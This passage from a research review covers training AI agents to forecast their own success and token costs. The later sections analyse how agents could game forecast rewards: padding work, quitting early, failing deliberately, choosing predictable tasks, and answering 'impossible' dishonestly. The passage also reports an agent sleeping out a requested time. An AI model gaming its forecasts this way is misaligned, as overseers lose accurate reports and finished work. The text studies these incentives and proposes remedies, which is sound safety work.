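Most of the improvement in ECE came from the agent learning that it usually fails. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. An agent that always predicted a 5.7% chance of success would have a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents scored 0.044 to 0.054, so they were at best slightly better.

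The better ranking on early steps is more impressive, but it comes from recognising which tasks are hard. The agent did not get detectably better at telling good attempts from bad ones on the same task. At most 20 of the 128 test tasks had both successful and failed attempts, so the test could have missed a small improvement.

The practical benefit of training depends on how someone uses the forecasts. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that belonged to successful attempts rose from 49% before training to between 56% and 66% after it. But if a user had attempted only the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence, the success rate would have been about 36% both before and after training.

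Training on recorded runs gave larger gains, though part of them came from run length. In three environments, AUROC rose from between 0.46 and 0.58 to between 0.68 and 0.85. Predictions based only on step number and output length scored 0.79 to 0.86. With the influence of those two measures removed, the trained agents still had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.81, compared with 0.48 to 0.53 before training. The exact formula for the calibration reward made little difference on a simulated shopping site, where six versions gave 0.82 to 0.88, while a reward without any calibration term gave 0.56.

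In live text-adventure games, the trained agent became better at telling apart attempts at the same task in the first few steps, but a comparison with the control couldn't establish that the calibration reward caused the improvement. A larger model, with 14 billion parameters, improved only from 0.70 to 0.73 on the household tasks, which could be chance. No one has reported a similar experiment with a frontier agent on long coding tasks.

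### Training agents to forecast costs

Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on small Sokoban puzzles with one box to give the forecasts used in BAGEN, which are either a range for the remaining tokens or the answer "impossible". They used supervised training on 794 examples with correct answers, then trained some versions further with reinforcement learning. Half of the 380 test cases were feasible.

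| Training | Correct on feasibility | Ranges containing the actual cost | Median error of range's midpoint | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 10.5% | 66% | 0.02 |
| Supervised, ±10% ranges | 90.3% | 26.3% | 45% | 0.28 |
| Same, then reinforcement learning | 89.2% | 27.9% | 39% | 0.29 |
| Supervised, ±30% ranges | 91.1% | 37.4% | 54% | 0.21 |
| Same, then reinforcement learning | 90.0% | 46.8% | 28% | 0.26 |
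| Supervised, ±1,000-token ranges | 90.0% | 89.5% | 170% | 0.09 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 50.0% | 0% | None | 0.10 |

The model learned less about feasibility than the rise in its score from 25.5% to about 90% suggests. Before training, it scored below the 50% it would have got by always giving the same answer. Lin and colleagues think it could already judge feasibility and mainly needed to learn the answer format.

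The 47% coverage also isn't a good measure of how well the model can learn to forecast costs, because the reward favours narrow ranges. A correct answer of "impossible" earns 0.2, and a range earns 1.8 times its score on the coverage-times-tightness measure described earlier.

If an agent is equally likely to need anywhere from 500 to 1,500 more tokens, the range with the highest average reward runs from about 960 to 1,500 and contains the actual number only 54% of the time. In the experiment, the version with the highest reward covered just 28% of outcomes.

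The same reward can also make a dishonest answer about success profitable. If a model's ranges have an average coverage-times-tightness score of $s$ on feasible runs, "impossible" pays better whenever

$$0.2\,(1-p) > 1.8\,p\,s.$$

With $s = 0.2$, that happens when the chance of success $p$ is below 36%, and with $s = 0.02$, when $p$ is below about 85%. A model that is bad at forecasting costs should therefore call most runs impossible, even ones it rates as likely to succeed.

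That probably explains why reinforcement learning failed without supervised training first. The model learned to answer "impossible" every time, which gave it a reward of 0.2 on half of the cases. Its average reward was therefore 0.10, five times what it had been before. Supervised training first didn't always prevent damage. One version's coverage still fell from 53% to 13% during reinforcement learning.

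Results on other tasks and with other models varied widely:

| Task | Model | Correct on feasibility | Ranges containing the actual cost | Median error of range's midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse (dollars) | Qwen2.5-7B | 85% | 79% | 16% |
| Search questions | Qwen2.5-7B | 56% | 57% | 9% |
| Sokoban | Llama-3.1-8B | 79% | 0% | 85% |
| Sokoban | Qwen3-4B | 73% | 0% | 2,713% |
| SWE-bench | Qwen2.5-7B | 29% | 0% | None |

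The models in the last three rows did worse than their feasibility scores suggest. On SWE-bench, which uses real software problems, the model learned neither forecast. Its average reward was 0.058, which is 0.2 times its 28.9% accuracy, so all of its correct answers must have been "impossible". The rewards of the two Sokoban models imply that nearly all of their correct answers were too.

The skill also transferred poorly. When Lin and colleagues moved trained models between Sokoban and search questions, the models earned only 17% to 36% of their reward on the original task. None of the three models got more than half of the feasibility answers right, and only one produced any ranges that contained the actual cost.

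If Lin and colleagues are right that the model can reason well enough to judge feasibility but not to forecast a cost range, it should learn to forecast success more easily than cost. The original Sokoban results fit this, but the search results don't. In search, the model's ranges were typically centred within 9% of the actual cost, while its feasibility answers were right only 56% of the time.

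The two scores also measure different things, since a yes-or-no answer is much more likely than a narrow range to be right by luck. Feasibility depends partly on cost, too. A fair comparison would measure how much training improves each forecast over a constant one, such as the average success rate or the median cost of past runs.

### Giving the agent someone else's forecast

An agent may not need to learn forecasting if another program can forecast for it. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) gave agents estimated probabilities and let them decide whether more information was worth its cost.

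Their simplest test has three boxes, one of which contains a prize. The agent can open a box as its final choice, or first check one, which multiplies the final prize by a discount $\gamma$. When Qwen3-8B knew the probabilities and could reason before answering, it followed the researchers' decision rule in 94% of cases. Without the probabilities it did so in 23%, but no agent could reliably follow the rule without them. It is more informative to compare the 94% with the 20% achieved by a version that had the probabilities but could not reason.

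The rule itself isn't always optimal. An agent following it checks a box unless one has a probability above $\gamma$. With probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25% and $\gamma = 0.6$, this earns 0.48 on average, while opening the likeliest box immediately earns 0.50.

A more realistic test let the agent answer a factual question directly or search first, at a cost. Searching pays if

$$\gamma\,p_{\text{search}} > p_{\text{direct}}.$$

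With $\gamma = 0.5$ and a 58% chance of being right after a search, the agent should search unless it has more than a 29% chance of being right without one. An overconfident agent would skip searches that it needs. Ding and colleagues therefore used past results to rescale the model's stated confidence and put the corrected figure in the prompt. The rescaling cut the expected calibration error from 0.62 to 0.03, but the average reward rose only slightly, from 0.283 to 0.293.

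In a third test, agents had to read data files of unknown format. They could test the format first, at a cost, or just run their code and see whether it worked. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent always tested first, even when running the code cost less. An agent that was also given the probability of each format, estimated by a tiny separate model, adapted to the costs and earned a reward of 0.268, compared with 0.259 for the first agent. In all three tests the agents knew what each action cost, so they never had to forecast costs.

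### Forecasts that an agent can make come true

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the forecaster can't affect the outcome. An agent that forecasts its own work can.

Suppose an agent forecasts a 90% limit of 1 million tokens and finishes after 600,000. Its quantile loss is $0.1 \times 400{,}000 = 40{,}000$. If it re-reads files until it has used exactly 1 million, its loss is zero. Agents can pad their work like this, since GPT-6 Astra sometimes slept until a requested time was up. An agent that reaches its forecast before finishing has an incentive to stop there and leave the work unfinished, because that would also bring its loss to zero.

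If the agent can choose its tasks, it can improve its forecasting score by picking ones with predictable outcomes. Under the Brier score, even an honest forecaster receives an average penalty of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of success. The penalty is 0.25 for a task with a 50% chance of success, but only about 0.05 for one with a 95% or 5% chance. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* similarly argues that rewarding advisers for accuracy encourages them to steer decisions towards more predictable actions.

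An agent may gain by failing on purpose if the reward for success is too small. Suppose the reward is $wY - (c-Y)^2$, where $Y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and $c$ is the agent's stated chance of success. An agent that honestly reports its chance $p$ gets an average reward of $p^2 - (1-w)p$. If $w = 0.5$ and $p = 0.4$, that is −0.04, whereas predicting failure and then deliberately failing gives 0. To remove this incentive, the reward for success has to be at least as large as the largest calibration penalty ($w \ge 1$). The experiment on household tasks met this condition, and task success did not fall noticeably.

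Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, analyse forecasts that influence what they predict. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts a probability $c$ that a bank will suffer a run, and readers react to it. The actual probability becomes

$$f(c) = c - 1.5\,(c-0.1)(c-0.6)(c-0.9).$$

In an example where an AI's forecast of a bank run affects the probability of the run, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each turn out to be accurate. But the AI would get the best average Brier score by forecasting 100%, which would largely cause the run by making its actual probability 94.6%.

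Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some scoring rules can make the highest-scoring forecast as close as desired to an honest one, provided that there are only two possible outcomes and the forecast has limited influence on which one occurs. This is impossible with more than two outcomes. A task either succeeds or fails, but its token use can take very many values, so changing the scoring rule is a more promising way to keep forecasts of success honest than forecasts of token use.

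### Ways to remove the incentive

One remedy for padding is to keep a price on every token. Suppose the agent loses $\beta A$ for its actual cost as well as the quantile loss. A wasted token below the forecast then costs it $\beta$ and saves $1-\tau$, so padding never pays if

$$\beta > 1-\tau.$$

For a 90% limit, $\beta$ must be above 0.1. With $\beta = 0.2$, the agent in the example has a loss of 160,000 if it stops at 600,000 tokens and 200,000 if it pads its work to 1 million.

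A Soviet bonus scheme from 1971 used the same idea. Weitzman, in *The new Soviet incentive model*, explains that a factory chose its own output target and earned $\beta$ for each unit it promised. It gained a smaller amount $\alpha$ for each unit above the target and lost a larger amount $\gamma$ for each unit below it. The best target is then one that the factory will meet with probability

$$\frac{\gamma-\beta}{\gamma-\alpha}.$$

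With $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 5.5$, this is 90%. The factory always earns something for extra output, so it has no reason to hold back once it reaches the target. Weitzman notes that the scheme would also work for contractors' cost estimates, with savings in place of output. The scheme is then equivalent to the quantile loss plus a charge for the actual cost.

Penalizing an agent for each token it uses doesn't stop it from quitting early, and can make quitting more attractive. With $\beta = 0.2$ and $\tau = 0.9$, each token lowers the agent's reward by a net 0.1 until the agent reaches its forecast, and by 1.1 after that. An agent that has passed its forecast might therefore abandon a task that is still worth finishing. To prevent this, the reward for success would have to outweigh the larger penalty.

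Separating the forecaster from the worker removes the worker's incentive to make the forecast come true, as long as the worker's reward doesn't depend on the forecast. TokenCast works this way. In a replay of recorded runs, Ouyang and colleagues used its forecasts to decide when to stop a run. This took 21.3% fewer tokens than a fixed budget while completing the same share of runs. The replay didn't test whether an agent would behave differently under such a system.

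Another option is to let the agent forecast but score it against runs it can't change. Lin and colleagues did this by training on finished logs. Researchers could also ask for the forecast in one session and run the task in another, as in the main test of running-time forecasts. But if training rewards the same model for both forecasting and doing the task, it could still learn to coordinate the two, for example by always forecasting 30 minutes and always taking 30 minutes. To prevent this, researchers must keep the reward for accurate forecasts from affecting how the model learns to do the task.

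Other proposals come from research on human experts and markets. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) point out that an in-house market on whether a product will launch could encourage sabotage. They identify scoring rules that avoid this but overpay the forecasters. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits that can reveal manipulation. Hudson proves that forecasters who compete for a fixed total reward have no incentive to influence the decision.

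| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Separate forecaster | Padding, early stopping and deliberate failure | Tested for accuracy and savings, not for manipulation |
| Scoring against finished or independent runs | Changing a run to fit its forecast | Lin and colleagues trained on finished runs; nobody has tested the effect on behaviour |
| Charge for actual cost | Padding | Theory only, for agents that forecast |
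| Large enough reward for success | Deliberate failure | Theory, and no noticeable loss of success in one live experiment |
| Tasks assigned by someone else | Choosing predictable tasks | Standard in experiments, but not tested as a remedy |
| Audits or competing forecasters | Manipulating the outcome | Theory and simulations, not tested on agents |

A fairly simple test for manipulation would be to train an agent on the accuracy of its cost forecasts, then run it on the same tasks with and without asking for a forecast first. If its costs cluster just below the forecast only in runs where it made one first, the agent is fitting its work to the forecast. Researchers could then use the run logs to see whether it does so by padding, quitting early or working more efficiently.
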